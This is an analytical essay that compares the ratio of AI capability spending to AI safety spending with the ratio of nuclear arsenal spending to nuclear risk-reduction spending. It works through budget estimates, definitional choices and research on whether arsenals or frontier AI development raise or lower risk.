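OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023, when it pledged to give a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The team was to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised share.

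The pledge also applied only to the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023. OpenAI's research computing has grown so much since then that the team's share would have been far below 20% by 2026 even if the company had kept the pledge.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that developers report how they divide their computing power, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development computing between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI took about 12%.

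A rough dollar figure follows in three steps.

1. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing in the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter costs as much as the third, the year's total will be $28.7 billion.
2. Research and development took an estimated 56% of OpenAI's computing bill in 2025. The same share at Anthropic would be $16 billion, and half that share would be $8 billion.
3. Safety's 6% of those amounts is $480 million to $960 million.

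The weakest step is the last one, because it extrapolates from one week in July to a whole year. A large training run that week would have lowered the safety share, and heavy testing before a release would have raised it. The estimate also depends on how Anthropic defines safety. If the 6% includes work on filters and refusals, some of it belongs in the broad count.

Even so, at the upper end of these figures, one company would be spending more on computing for safety than Coefficient is likely to give to the whole field. Counting only grants leaves out a sum of similar size. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators monitor these measurements from inside the company, which would make later estimates more reliable.

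OpenAI has not published a comparable share. Its research computing may cost $28 billion in 2026, and 6% of that would be about $1.7 billion. This is useful only as a high estimate, because there is no evidence that OpenAI devotes as large a share of its computing to safety as Anthropic, which has made safety central to its identity since its founding.

In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing power to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. NVIDIA valued the commitment at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year.

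### Where the quoted ratios come from

Estimates of the ratio of AI investment to safety spending range from about 100 to 1 to 10,000 to 1. People often credit the higher figure to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. We can't check it without the two amounts behind it. But if we take investment to be the four big technology companies' 2025 capital expenditure of $410 billion, safety spending would have to be $41 million, less than a tenth of what philanthropic funders alone gave that year. So the ratio can't describe all safety spending in 2025, though it could describe public research grants.

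Mixing years can also produce a ratio close to 10,000. Dividing 2025 capital expenditure by 80,000 Hours' estimate of $50 million for safety in 2020 gives 8,200, while dividing it by 2025 grants gives 800 to 850. AI safety spending has grown about tenfold since 2020, even counting only grants, so a writer who updates only the investment figure will exaggerate the gap about tenfold.

It is just as easy to get a ratio of about 100 to 1. Running OpenAI and Anthropic cost about $47 billion in 2025, 90 to 100 times the AI safety grants made that year. The grant total leaves out what the two companies spent on safety themselves.

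Counting papers instead of money gives much lower ratios. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI, or about one in eight. It also found that research at AI companies increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing before release.

| Ratio | What is on top | What is on the bottom |
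|---|---|---|
| 7 | Other papers on generative AI, January 2020 to March 2025 | Papers on safety and reliability |
| 16 | Anthropic's other research computing, one week in July 2026 | Anthropic's computing for safety |
| 28 | Other staff at four developers | Full-time safety staff |
| 90–100 | Full cost of OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Philanthropic grants, 2025 |
| 800–850 | Capital expenditure of four technology companies, 2025 | Philanthropic grants, 2025 |
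| 8,200 | Capital expenditure of four technology companies, 2025 | Spending on the worst AI risks, 2020 |

The first three ratios describe how research organizations divide their effort. They are low partly because they leave out the cost of serving customers and building data centers. The paper count probably overstates safety's share the most, since companies have commercial reasons to keep capability research secret and fewer reasons to hide safety findings. Counting "reliability" as safety also overstates that share, because the category includes making products work properly.

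### Three counts

The narrow count includes grants for AI safety and the developers' full-time safety staff. Its high figure adds the Alignment Project and assumes that all of Anthropic's safety computing is used for work done only for safety. The middle count adds the OpenAI Foundation, the allowance for governments and, even in its low figure, Anthropic's safety computing. Its high figure also applies the same 6% share to OpenAI and includes NVIDIA's donation.

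The broad count is the most speculative, because nobody publishes the cost of refusals, filters and weight security. The low figure assumes that OpenAI's product safety work and safety research together take 3% of its research computing, half the share Anthropic estimated for itself. The high figure raises the share at both companies to 12.5%, the proportion of papers on safety and reliability. A share of papers is a poor measure of a share of spending, but this one covers the right mix of safety research and product work.

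None of the totals includes computing used for safety work at Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers, so actual spending could exceed even the high figures. Calculating a ratio from any of these totals requires subtracting the developers' own safety spending from the capability total.

| Item, 2026, millions of dollars | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic grants | 710–1,380 | 840–1,630 | 840–1,630 |
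| Government institutes and research programs | 0–35 | 100–300 | 100–300 |
| Safety staff at four developers | 110–560 | 110–560 | 110–560 |
| Computing for safety at Anthropic | 0–960 | 480–960 | 480–2,010 |
| Computing for safety at OpenAI | 0 | 0–1,680 | 840–3,500 |
| Computing donated by NVIDIA | 0 | 0–50 | 0–50 |
| **Low figure** | **820** | **1,530** | **2,370** |
| **High figure** | **2,935** | **5,180** | **8,050** |

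## Working out both ratios on matching definitions

On the middle count, the nine nuclear-armed states spend about $38 on their arsenals for every dollar that goes to reducing nuclear risk. OpenAI and Anthropic together spend between $22 and $77 for every dollar that anyone spends on AI safety. The nuclear ratio lies inside the AI range, so these figures show no clear difference between the two fields. Depending on the definitions used, the current nuclear ratio ranges from about 5 to about 200, and the AI ratio from 5 to 900.

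### The fiscal 2008 ratio

For fiscal 2008, Schwartz and Choubey counted $29.1 billion for the US arsenal and $5.2 billion for what they called nuclear threat reduction, a ratio of 5.6 to 1. Their tables are detailed enough to show how much this ratio depends on how they classified each program.

| Change to the fiscal 2008 figures | Ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6 |
| Count only nonproliferation programs ($997 million) as risk reduction | 29 |
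| Add preparation for a nuclear attack ($700 million) to risk reduction | 5.0 |
| Leave out the FBI ($568 million) | 6.3 |
| Move security at warhead sites ($865 million) from the arsenal to risk reduction | 4.7 |
| Move dismantlement ($135 million) from risk reduction to the arsenal | 5.8 |
| Count nuclear intelligence (about $5 billion) as risk reduction | 2.9 |
| Count nuclear intelligence as arsenal spending | 6.6 |

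Most of these changes matter little, but two matter a lot. Nonproliferation was only 19% of threat reduction spending, and most of the rest went to securing material, including radiation detectors at American ports. Intelligence is a bigger problem, because nobody outside the government can separate nuclear intelligence spending from the rest. Schwartz and Choubey thought at least a tenth of the national intelligence budget might concern nuclear weapons in some way, but left intelligence spending out because they had no reliable figure.

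The FBI's share is also a guess. The bureau does not divide its counterterrorism budget by type of weapon, so the estimate includes a fifth of that budget as spending on nuclear threats.

### The warhead account and the nonproliferation account

The easiest current ratio to calculate uses two accounts at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), one for warheads and one for nonproliferation. The Congressional Research Service lists both for fiscal 2026 and 2027. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* gives the 2025 amounts, $19.3 billion for warheads and $2.4 billion for nonproliferation.

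| Warhead account divided by | 2025, enacted | 2026, enacted | 2026, with one-off funds | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole nonproliferation account | 8.1 | 8.6 | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| The same account without counterterrorism and emergency response | – | 10.8 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| The line for nonproliferation and arms control | – | 96 | 114 | 128 |

The one-off funds are $3.9 billion from the 2025 budget reconciliation law, all for the warhead account. The NNSA has until 2029 to use the money but expects to commit most of it in 2026, so 10.3 is slightly too high for a single year.

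The second row rises faster than the first because of the proposed shift from securing material to emergency response. If risk reduction is defined as keeping bombs and bomb material out of the wrong hands, the ratio rises by half in a year, from 10.8 to 16.2. Using the whole account, it rises by only a third.

The ratio of 128 to 1 is calculated correctly, but it is a poor summary because it compares spending on every American warhead laboratory and factory with one budget line of $214 million. It leaves out the much larger research budget for detecting nuclear tests and secret weapons programs.

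Congress may not approve the full 2027 request. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would give the NNSA as a whole 17% less than the administration requested, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the entire cut came from warheads, the ratio would be 9.1 instead of 11.5.

In 2008, the warhead lines that Schwartz and Choubey list added up to about $6.3 billion, and the nonproliferation account was $1.7 billion. The warhead account included emergency response that year. Moving it to the nonproliferation account, to match today's accounts, gives a 2008 ratio of 3.4, compared with 8.6 in 2026. Warhead spending more than tripled over those years, before adjusting for inflation, while nonproliferation spending grew by about 30%.

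### The whole US arsenal

Warhead work is less than a third of what the US arsenal costs. The Congressional Budget Office total for 2025 is $65.9 billion, which is 24.8 times the $2.66 billion for US national programs in the middle count. With ICAN's total of $69.2 billion, the ratio is 26.0.

On the narrow count, only $322 million of the US money qualifies, and the ratio is 205.

The arsenal figure is for 2025 and the risk reduction figure is for 2026, but the one-year difference hardly matters. Using the nonproliferation account alone, with both figures for 2025, gives a ratio of 27.5.

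The nuclear share of the Department of War's Cooperative Threat Reduction program is uncertain, but this makes little difference either. Leaving out the whole program would raise the ratio from 24.8 to 27.8.

Most of the apparent rise in the US ratio since 2008, from 5.6 to 25, comes from differences in what each calculation includes. Schwartz and Choubey searched many agencies for risk reduction spending, while the $2.66 billion comes from two. Using only the nonproliferation account and emergency response as the denominator in both periods gives 16 for 2008 and 27.5 for 2025. That is still a large increase, and probably an underestimate, because Schwartz and Choubey counted bombers in full, whereas the Congressional Budget Office counts a quarter of the cost of most of them. This makes the 2008 ratio too high by comparison.

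The ratio is likely to keep rising. The fiscal 2027 requests are $98 billion for nuclear weapons and $2.62 billion for the two departments' risk reduction programs, or 37 to 1.

### Moving the borderline items

Some of the arsenal budget pays for things that also make a nuclear disaster less likely. Risk reduction spending is so small by comparison that moving just 1% of US arsenal spending into it lowers the ratio by a fifth.

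| Item moved to risk reduction | Amount | US ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.8 |
| Dismantling retired warheads | $82 million | 24.1 |
| Secure transport of warheads and material | $449 million | 21.1 |
| Security at warhead laboratories and factories | $1,245 million | 16.6 |
| All of the above (the broad count) | $1,776 million | 14.5 |
| Early warning alone | $6,700 million | 6.3 |
| Everything in this table | $8,476 million | 5.2 |

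Dismantlement is only added to the denominator, since the arsenal total never included it.

Whether to count early warning as risk reduction matters more than everything else in the table combined. The Congressional Budget Office describes these satellites and radars as systems that detect incoming attacks and "rule out false alarms." A false alarm could start a nuclear war by mistake, so there is a serious case for counting some of this money. But the middle count excludes it because commanders also rely on the same equipment to decide when to use the arsenal, and a country without nuclear weapons would need much less of it.

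One compromise would be to count only part of the cost of early warning as risk reduction. Counting half gives a ratio of 10.4, and counting a tenth gives 19.6. Nothing in the budget supports one share over another, so a broad ratio that includes early warning mostly reflects the choice of share.

Locks against unauthorized use have no published cost. The Department of Energy plans to develop and deploy a new system for managing their codes, but it includes the work in a larger program for maintaining warheads. The locks would have to cost about $2.5 billion a year to halve the ratio. This is over 40% of the $5.9 billion budget for maintaining, upgrading and dismantling every US warhead, which seems far too much for locks.

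Spending on guards is harder to classify in principle. It reduces risk, because the Department of Energy employs more than 2,200 officers to prevent the theft of warheads, which would be a catastrophe. But it is also a cost of the arsenal, because the guards would not be needed without it. Schwartz and Choubey accepted that guarding fits both categories and counted it with the arsenal, to show the full cost of the decision to have nuclear weapons.

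Security spending is probably best left out of risk reduction spending. The Department of Energy wants more money for security in 2027 partly because it is expanding production of plutonium cores. Under the broad count, which includes security, building more warheads would therefore increase risk reduction spending. The same is true of secure transport, where the proposed increase is 31%.

Even dismantlement has two purposes, since the Department of Energy recovers parts and material from old warheads for use in existing weapons. Dismantlement spending is only $82 million, so it hardly matters whether it is counted as weapons spending or risk reduction spending.

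### The world ratio

The world calculation uses ICAN's $118.8 billion and the totals that include the two Vienna agencies and private foundations.

- Broad: ($118.8 billion − $1.8 billion) ÷ $4.9 billion = 24
- Middle: $118.8 billion ÷ $3.1 billion = 38
- Narrow: $118.8 billion ÷ $0.8 billion = 149

The world's middle ratio is higher than the American one, but the count excludes other governments' national programs, so the difference does not show that those governments neglect risk reduction. If their programs were as large, relative to their arsenals, as the American ones, the middle ratio would be 23.

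There could also be an error in the other direction. With the higher assumptions for China and Russia, world spending on nuclear arsenals totals $147.6 billion and the middle ratio is 47. The same two adjustments give ranges of 14 to 30 for the broad ratio and 115 to 185 for the narrow one.

Using figures from a later year would keep the result within these limits. The US request for nuclear weapons rose by $18 billion between fiscal 2025 and 2026. Adding that amount to the world total raises the middle ratio from 38 to 44.

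### The AI ratios

The AI safety counts are for 2026, so the capability totals must be for 2026 as well. The capital expenditure total for that year is the planned $740 billion.

Estimating the full costs of OpenAI and Anthropic for 2026 takes one more step, because their costs were much higher in the third quarter than earlier in the year. If the fourth quarter matches the third, Anthropic's costs for 2026 come to about $48 billion, excluding the charges for matching employees' donations, or 3.1 times its third-quarter costs. Applying the same multiple to OpenAI's third-quarter costs gives about $70 billion, for a combined $118 billion. By coincidence, this almost equals what the nine nuclear-armed states spent on their arsenals in 2025.

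OpenAI might spend $28 billion on research computing. The safety spending in the ratio covers the whole field, so the computing figure also has to include Anthropic's estimated $8 billion to $16 billion, which makes the total $36 billion to $44 billion.

The numerator of each ratio in the grid excludes the developers' own safety work. The lower number in each cell uses the high estimate of safety spending, and the higher number uses the low estimate.

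| Capability total, 2026 | Broad safety count ($2.4–8.1 billion) | Middle safety count ($1.5–5.2 billion) | Narrow safety count ($0.8–2.9 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of four technology companies, $740 billion | 90–310 | 140–480 | 250–900 |
| Full cost of OpenAI and Anthropic, $118 billion | 14–49 | 22–77 | 40–144 |
| Research computing at OpenAI and Anthropic, $36–44 billion | 5–15 | 8–23 | 15–44 |

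The AI ratio depends most on which capability total is used. Switching from research computing to capital expenditure multiplies the ratio by almost 20, while switching from the broad safety count to the narrow one multiplies it by about three. The nuclear ratio depends more on how risk reduction spending is counted. Choosing between the broad and narrow counts changes the ratio sixfold, while reasonable estimates of the world's arsenal spending differ by only about a quarter.

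The middle row probably understates the AI ratio, because it leaves out frontier development at Google, Meta and xAI. If the five developers together spend a little over twice as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, as they seem to have done in 2025, the middle range becomes 48 to 160. That range is probably too high, because it includes the other three companies' costs in the numerator but not their safety computing in the denominator. Anthropic's figures alone provide a check that avoids this mismatch. Its full cost is 50 to 100 times its estimated spending on safety computing, which excludes the pay of its safety staff.

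### Comparing like with like

The table below pairs full developer cost with arsenal spending, and research computing with modernization. Modernization makes up 56% of planned US costs. If the other eight nuclear-armed states divide their budgets the same way, it accounts for about $67 billion of the world total.

| What each ratio compares | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|
| All arsenal spending or full developer cost, broad count | 24 (14–30) | 14–49 |
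| The same, middle count | 38 (23–47) | 22–77 |
| The same, narrow count | 149 (115–185) | 40–144 |
| Modernization or research computing, broad count | 14 (8–17) | 5–15 |
| The same, middle count | 21 (13–26) | 8–23 |
| The same, narrow count | 83 (65–104) | 15–44 |

The nuclear and AI ratios are similar on the broad and middle counts, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that they are equal. On the middle count, the estimates are consistent with an AI ratio more than three times the nuclear ratio, or with a nuclear ratio twice the AI ratio.

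The narrow ratios differ more. The nuclear ratio is probably higher than the AI ratio when the numerator is total spending, and it is two to six times higher when the numerator is modernization or research. One reason is that philanthropic funders are giving 24 to 46 times as much for AI safety as foundations give for nuclear risk, and nearly all of this giving meets the narrow definition.

However, the narrow nuclear count is stricter than the narrow AI count. It excludes a program for protecting foreign nuclear sites because the program also helps American reactor exporters. Nobody has screened the AI grants in the same way, and some of them surely pay for work with a second purpose. If only half of the grant money passed such a test, the AI ratio for full developer cost would range from 52 to 250, which includes the nuclear figure of 149. The gap between the two narrow ratios could therefore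 come from the difference in screening.

The broad ratios have a different weakness, which is that reclassifying one item can change them greatly. Early warning is about a tenth of US arsenal spending, and counting it as risk reduction instead cuts the US ratio by three-quarters. AI developers may have an item of similar size, such as training models to follow instructions, that could be counted either as safety or as other development spending. Moving a tenth of full developer cost into the middle safety count would reduce the AI ratio from 22–77 to about 6–8. Similar broad ratios are therefore weak evidence that the two fields treat safety alike.

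In each of the six pairs, the two ratios differ by less than a factor of ten. Mismatched definitions can produce larger gaps in either direction. Dividing AI capital expenditure by the narrow safety count gives a ratio 10 to 38 times the broad nuclear ratio, which makes AI look reckless by comparison. Dividing AI research computing by the broad safety count makes AI look responsible, because the narrow nuclear ratio is 10 to 31 times as high.

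When AI spending is measured by capital expenditure, the AI ratio can be ten times the nuclear one even if safety spending is counted the same way for both. On the middle count of safety spending, it is 4 to 13 times as high. Perhaps half of the $740 billion in capital expenditure goes to frontier AI, and counting only that half reduces the gap to between 2 and 6 times.

The low and high figures for the middle AI safety count are $3.65 billion apart, and OpenAI's safety computing accounts for $1.68 billion of that gap, or 46%. A single published figure from OpenAI would remove that part of the uncertainty in the denominator.

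### Errors to avoid

Most misleading ratios come from dividing two correct numbers that cover different things.

| Error | Example | Result | With matching figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country with the world | World arsenal spending ÷ US risk reduction programs | 45 | 25 for the United States, 38 for the world |
| One year with ten | Ten-year cost of US nuclear forces ($946 billion) ÷ one year of US risk reduction | 356 | 36, using the yearly average |
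| Total investment with research alone | Capital expenditure ÷ the middle safety count, presented as a ratio for AI research | 140–480 | 8–23 |
| One company with the whole field | OpenAI's research computing ÷ the middle safety count | 5–18 | 8–23, with Anthropic added |
| Different years | Capital expenditure in 2026 ÷ philanthropic grants in 2025 | About 1,500 | 800–850, with both in 2025 |

Mixing requests with enacted amounts is harder to notice because it may barely change a single ratio. Dividing the 2027 warhead request by the enacted 2026 nonproliferation account gives 11.6, almost the same as the 11.5 from using two requests. But the mix is misleading when someone compares years, because a rise from 8.6 in 2026 to 11.5 in 2027 reflects what the administration wants, which Congress has not yet funded. ICAN's US total has the same problem.

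Even careful work can also contain percentage errors. Schwartz and Choubey wrote that missile defense received 56% more than threat reduction in fiscal 2008. By their own figures, $9.2 billion and $5.2 billion, it received 78% more; threat reduction received 56% as much as missile defense. They also put emergency preparedness at 0.008% of nuclear spending, but $445 million out of $52.4 billion is 0.8%. Printing the two dollar amounts beside a ratio, with the year and the country, lets a reader catch mistakes like these.

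## Checking whether arsenal and capability spending create risk

A ratio of 38 to 1 is alarming if the larger sum increases the danger that the smaller sum is meant to reduce. For nuclear weapons, this assumes that arsenal spending makes a disaster more likely or more deadly. The comparison with AI assumes the same about capability investment. Many strategists reject the first assumption, and some AI developers reject the second. If they are right, a high ratio could coexist with low risk.

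### The case that arsenals prevent war

The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work shaped nuclear strategy in the 1960s, argued that when two states can destroy each other, a threat to start a nuclear war on purpose is hard to believe because neither would gain from it. But a state can take steps, such as opening fire at a border, that might lead to nuclear war even if nobody wants it. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Fear of losing control gives both sides a reason to avoid small wars as well as large ones. Removing all risk of escalation would therefore also remove much of the deterrent.

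*Conflicts that leave something to chance* turns this idea into a formal model in which the length of a conventional war affects the chance of an accidental nuclear exchange. The model predicts fewer but more aggressive and decisive wars in the nuclear era. It also implies that nuclear-armed states may need larger conventional forces, so nuclear weapons may save less money than they seem to.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz went further, arguing in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that more nuclear-armed states might be better because the weapons make war too destructive to be worth starting. In *Nuclear myths and political realities* (1990), he called them "a tremendous force for peace" that offers security at reasonable cost. He expected even weak states to become cautious. According to The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, he thought that Iraq would behave more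 carefully with the bomb than without it, and that if deterrence failed, a few warheads would probably shock both sides into stopping.

Waltz's argument concerns whether a state has nuclear weapons, not how many it has or what it pays for them. In his view, a state needs only enough to retaliate after an attack. Someone could accept his whole argument and still think that most of the $119 billion spent each year does not make war any less likely.

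### Accidents, organizations and arms races

*The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book-length debate between Waltz and Scott Sagan, sets this view against Sagan's view that more nuclear-armed states will make the world less stable. As summarized in Stanford FSI's *Arms Control*, Sagan argues that even if leaders are rational, the military organizations and civilian bureaucracies that control the weapons do not always act as a careful leader would. Officers may favor attacking a rival before it finishes its own bomb. Routines may leave forces exposed to a first strike, or allow an accident. Sagan's history of the Cuban missile crisis describes several mishaps that could have set off a nuclear exchange while leaders on both sides were trying to avoid one.

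Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) called the debate an unfair fight, since Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. The joke leaves out the wars that deterrence may have prevented. If nuclear weapons lower the yearly chance of a great-power war that would kill 50 million people by one percentage point, they save an average of 500,000 lives a year. If they also create a 0.1% yearly chance of a nuclear war that would kill a billion people, they cause an average of one million deaths a year. Halving the chance of nuclear war would make the two figures equal, and nobody can measure either chance that precisely.

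The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is only limited evidence that the risk has been low. The United States has had a nuclear-armed rival for 77 years, since the first Soviet test in 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% each year, there would still have been a 46% chance of avoiding one for the whole period. The record is strong evidence only against yearly risks above about 4%.

A separate objection is that spending can feed an arms race. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) list several reasons why states modernize their arsenals, including aging equipment, lobbying and the lack of treaties. They think perhaps the most important is that every nuclear-armed state wants to be sure it could still retaliate as its rivals' weapons and defenses improve. One state's spending on its own security then gives its rivals a reason to spend more, and all of them can end up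 poorer without being safer.

### Studies of nuclear weapons and conflict

Political scientists have looked for these effects in records of past disputes. They usually compare pairs of states, year by year, according to whether both, one or neither had nuclear weapons.

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) studied all pairs of states in the world and found that war was less likely when both had nuclear weapons and more likely when only one did. Pairs of nuclear-armed states also took more risks in minor disputes. This fits the stability-instability paradox, the idea that smaller conflicts feel safer to start when nuclear war seems very unlikely.

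Earlier work found that pairs of nuclear-armed states differed from other pairs in both wars and minor disputes. It implied that they were 2.7 million times less likely to go to war, a number probably so large because there were few wars to learn from. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) changed the method in several ways, including controlling for earlier conflict, and found that these pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars, nor more or less aggressive in minor disputes.

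Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict within pairs of states where only one had nuclear weapons, apparently because nuclear-armed states expand their interests. Suh (2023) reanalyzed this result in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* and found that it depended heavily on including every pair of states and treating them as comparable. With other methods, the evidence that nuclear weapons make their owners more aggressive weakened, but a deterrent effect held up, in that other states were less likely to start military disputes with a nuclear-armed state.

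In *Nuclear weapons as shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) reached a similar conclusion after studying international crises between 1945 and 2000. Opponents of nuclear-armed states were more reluctant to use violence, although the weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. States still developing nuclear weapons had more crises, which is a reason to fund nonproliferation even if finished arsenals keep the peace.

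The choice of comparison matters because most pairs of states have nothing to fight about. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, measured conflict from 1954 to 2010 on a scale based on military hostility and deaths. The average was 0.25 for pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons, 0.04 where one did and 0.01 where neither did. The 25-fold difference between nuclear-armed and non-nuclear pairs can't be read as the effect of the weapons, because states with dangerous enemies are more likely to build a bomb, and the non-nuclear pairs include states with little reason to fight, such as Tanzania and Turkey. Even among the 44 nuclear-armed pairs, 25 had no conflict.

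Bailo and Goldsmith therefore built an artificial comparison for each of three pairs of rival countries. For India and Pakistan, they took a weighted mix of other pairs with a similar record of conflict before 1990, the first year both countries had nuclear weapons. They chose the weights using 21 predictors, such as military strength, trade and distance. The mix estimates how much conflict India and Pakistan would have had if they had not both had nuclear weapons. The estimated effect is the difference between their actual conflict after 1990 and that of the mix.

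Conflict between India and Pakistan rose above the level of the artificial pair, as the paradox predicts. It did not do so between China and India or between North Korea and the United States. The result for North Korea is the weakest of the three, because the data cover only four years after its first nuclear test in 2006. The paper's theory could explain why the other two pairs differ. Pakistan is militarily weaker than India but cares more about Kashmir, so nuclear weapons let it take risks that India's larger army would otherwise deter. China and India both cared less about their border.

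Nuclear-armed rivals may also have moved some of their fighting to other countries. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier studies gave mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflict, in which states fight each other through proxies. When they included a measure of it, they found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to fight this way. Counting only direct wars between two rivals can therefore miss a war they are supporting in a third country.

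The best-supported finding is that nuclear weapons discourage direct attacks on the states that own them. The evidence that they reduce war overall is much weaker. None of these studies can estimate the chance of nuclear war, because no two nuclear-armed states have fought one. They also compare having nuclear weapons with not having them, whereas a spending ratio changes with how much nuclear-armed states spend.

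### Whether modernization can lower risk

Some new weapons plausibly make war less likely. A government that fears losing its missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to launch them as soon as it gets a warning, which is dangerous if the warning is false. Missile submarines are hard to find, so a government that has them can wait before launching. According to Kristensen and Korda, the first states to put nuclear weapons on submarines defended the decision on these grounds.

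A little statistical evidence supports valuing an arsenal's ability to survive an attack over its size. Higgins, in *Survivability not superiority*, found that states with an assured ability to retaliate were more likely to win nuclear crises, but found insufficient evidence that having more weapons gave an advantage. The dataset is very small, though, and winning a crisis is different from avoiding a war.

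Spending too late can also be dangerous. Britain's new missile submarines are behind schedule, and refits of the old ones have run late. Kristensen and Korda note that patrols reportedly lengthened from 60–70 days in the 1970s to 150–200 days in recent years, and that the longer patrols may have contributed to operating errors and accidents. Here, spending on new submarines could reduce risk even though it raises the ratio.

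Newer warheads can also use explosives that are much less likely to go off in a fire or a plane crash. The new American B61-12 bomb has a guided tail that makes it more accurate, so it can destroy the same target with a smaller explosion and less fallout. Critics argue that a president might be more willing to use a bomb that kills fewer bystanders.

The opposing case is stronger for other new weapons. Many new missiles carry several warheads that can hit different targets, so one missile could destroy the weapons in up to ten silos. Kristensen and Korda explain that this puts pressure on the other side to fire first in a crisis, before it loses its own missiles. Submarines that patrol close to an enemy's coast can add to the pressure, because their missiles arrive much sooner than ones fired from another continent.

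A ratio of nuclear weapons spending to risk reduction spending counts missile submarines and land-based missiles in the same way, though they may affect risk differently. The Congressional Budget Office's ten-year projection includes $228 billion for the submarines and $140 billion for the missiles. Some argue that weapons able to survive a first strike are stabilizing, which favors the submarines, since the missiles sit in fixed silos that an enemy can target. Supporters of the silos reply that an attacker would have to use hundreds of warheads to destroy them all, which might discourage an attack.

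Saving money can increase nuclear risk. Five nuclear-armed states have missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and building one such missile may cost less than building two separate ones. But a country under attack from one can't tell which kind of warhead is coming, and might respond as if it were nuclear.

### What a warhead costs

Spending doesn't measure danger, because arsenals of similar size cost very different amounts. Based on ICAN's spending estimates and warhead numbers, the United States spends $13.7 million a year per warhead and Russia spends $1.8 million. The table also uses estimates of explosive power, measured in Hiroshima bombs, that ICAN takes from the Nuclear Ban Monitor.

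| State | Warheads, including retired ones | Spending per warhead, 2025 | Explosive power, in Hiroshima bombs | Spending per Hiroshima bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | $1.8 million | 64,719 | $0.15 million |
| United States | 5,042 | $13.7 million | 45,244 | $1.5 million |
| China | 620 | $21.8 million | 20,383 | $0.7 million |
| France | 370 | $20.9 million | 2,733 | $2.8 million |
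| United Kingdom | 225 | $56.0 million | 1,500 | $8.4 million |
| India | 190 | $14.9 million | 351 | $8.1 million |
| Pakistan | 170 | $8.8 million | 226 | $6.6 million |
| Israel | 90 | $13.6 million | 165 | $7.4 million |
| North Korea | 60 | $10.9 million | 200 | $3.3 million |

Russia has 43% more explosive power than the United States for about a seventh of the money. Part of the gap comes from the weak estimate of Russian spending. But even under the older assumption that nuclear weapons take 13% of Russia's military spending, Russia would spend $4.6 million per warhead, a third of the American figure. Lower wages explain some of the rest, and so does timing. Russia has almost finished replacing its Soviet-era weapons, while the United States is in the middle of replacing nearly everything.

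Low-cost weapons can still be dangerous. Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat, is more than eight years behind schedule and has failed in most of its tests. One failure in 2025 badly damaged the launch site. Britain's warheads are the most expensive in the table partly because even a small force needs a fleet of submarines, and their cost doesn't make each one 30 times as dangerous as a Russian warhead.

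Changes over time also suggest that spending doesn't track the number of warheads. The world had around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has 12,187 now, a fall of more than 80%. Yet spending in 2025 was the highest ICAN has recorded, though its records don't go back far enough for a comparison with Cold War budgets. During 2025, spending rose by 16.5%, while the number of warheads available for use rose by only about 130, or 1.4%, according to Kristensen and Korda.

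Having fewer warheads limits how much damage a war could do, but the likelihood of war depends more on alert levels, warning systems and relations between governments than on the number of warheads. The end of New START in February 2026 had no immediate effect on what the United States or Russia spent, so a spending ratio for that month would not have reflected one of the most important changes in nuclear risk in years.

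### Whether AI capability work can lower risk

AI has no comparable record to study, so the claims about capability investment rest mostly on reasoning. One claim is that safety researchers need capable models. A model that can't make plans or recognize a test can't deceive its developers in a sophisticated way, so researchers can't use it to check whether their methods would catch such deception. Anthropic has long given this as a reason for building frontier models.

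The argument is sound, but it justifies only some of the spending. Researchers need access to a capable model, which they can have without working for the company that trained it. They also need time to study it before the next one arrives. Some of the 94% of research computing that Anthropic did not count as safety work was used to build the models that safety researchers study, but a company that built models mainly to study them would presumably use more than the other 6% for studying them.

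Safety spending, the denominator of the ratio, can also increase capability. Safety researchers helped develop a method of training models on human judgments of their answers, and that method later made chatbots good enough to sell.

A second claim is that the world is safer if a careful developer is at the frontier, because less careful ones would get there anyway. This depends partly on how much the added competition increases each developer's risk. As an invented example, suppose a careless developer is certain to build a dangerous system first, with a 10% chance of catastrophe. If a careful rival with a 4% chance then enters the race and wins half the time, the average risk falls to 7%. But if competition leads both companies to cut back on testing, and this raises each one's risk by half, the average is 10.5%, slightly higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

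That calculation also assumes that only the winner's system poses a risk. If the careless developer builds its system a year later anyway, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 13.6% even without any cut in testing. The careful developer then has to use its lead well, for example by building defenses or persuading governments to set rules for everyone.

The main question is therefore how much competition weakens safety. A developer that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers, staff and investors to a rival that doesn't. Anthropic is willing to slow down only if the whole industry does, which suggests that even a company founded to be careful feels this pressure. States in an arms race are in a similar position. Each would prefer that everyone spent less but won't cut its own spending first. The AI race may be harder to stop, because winning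 it also brings in revenue.

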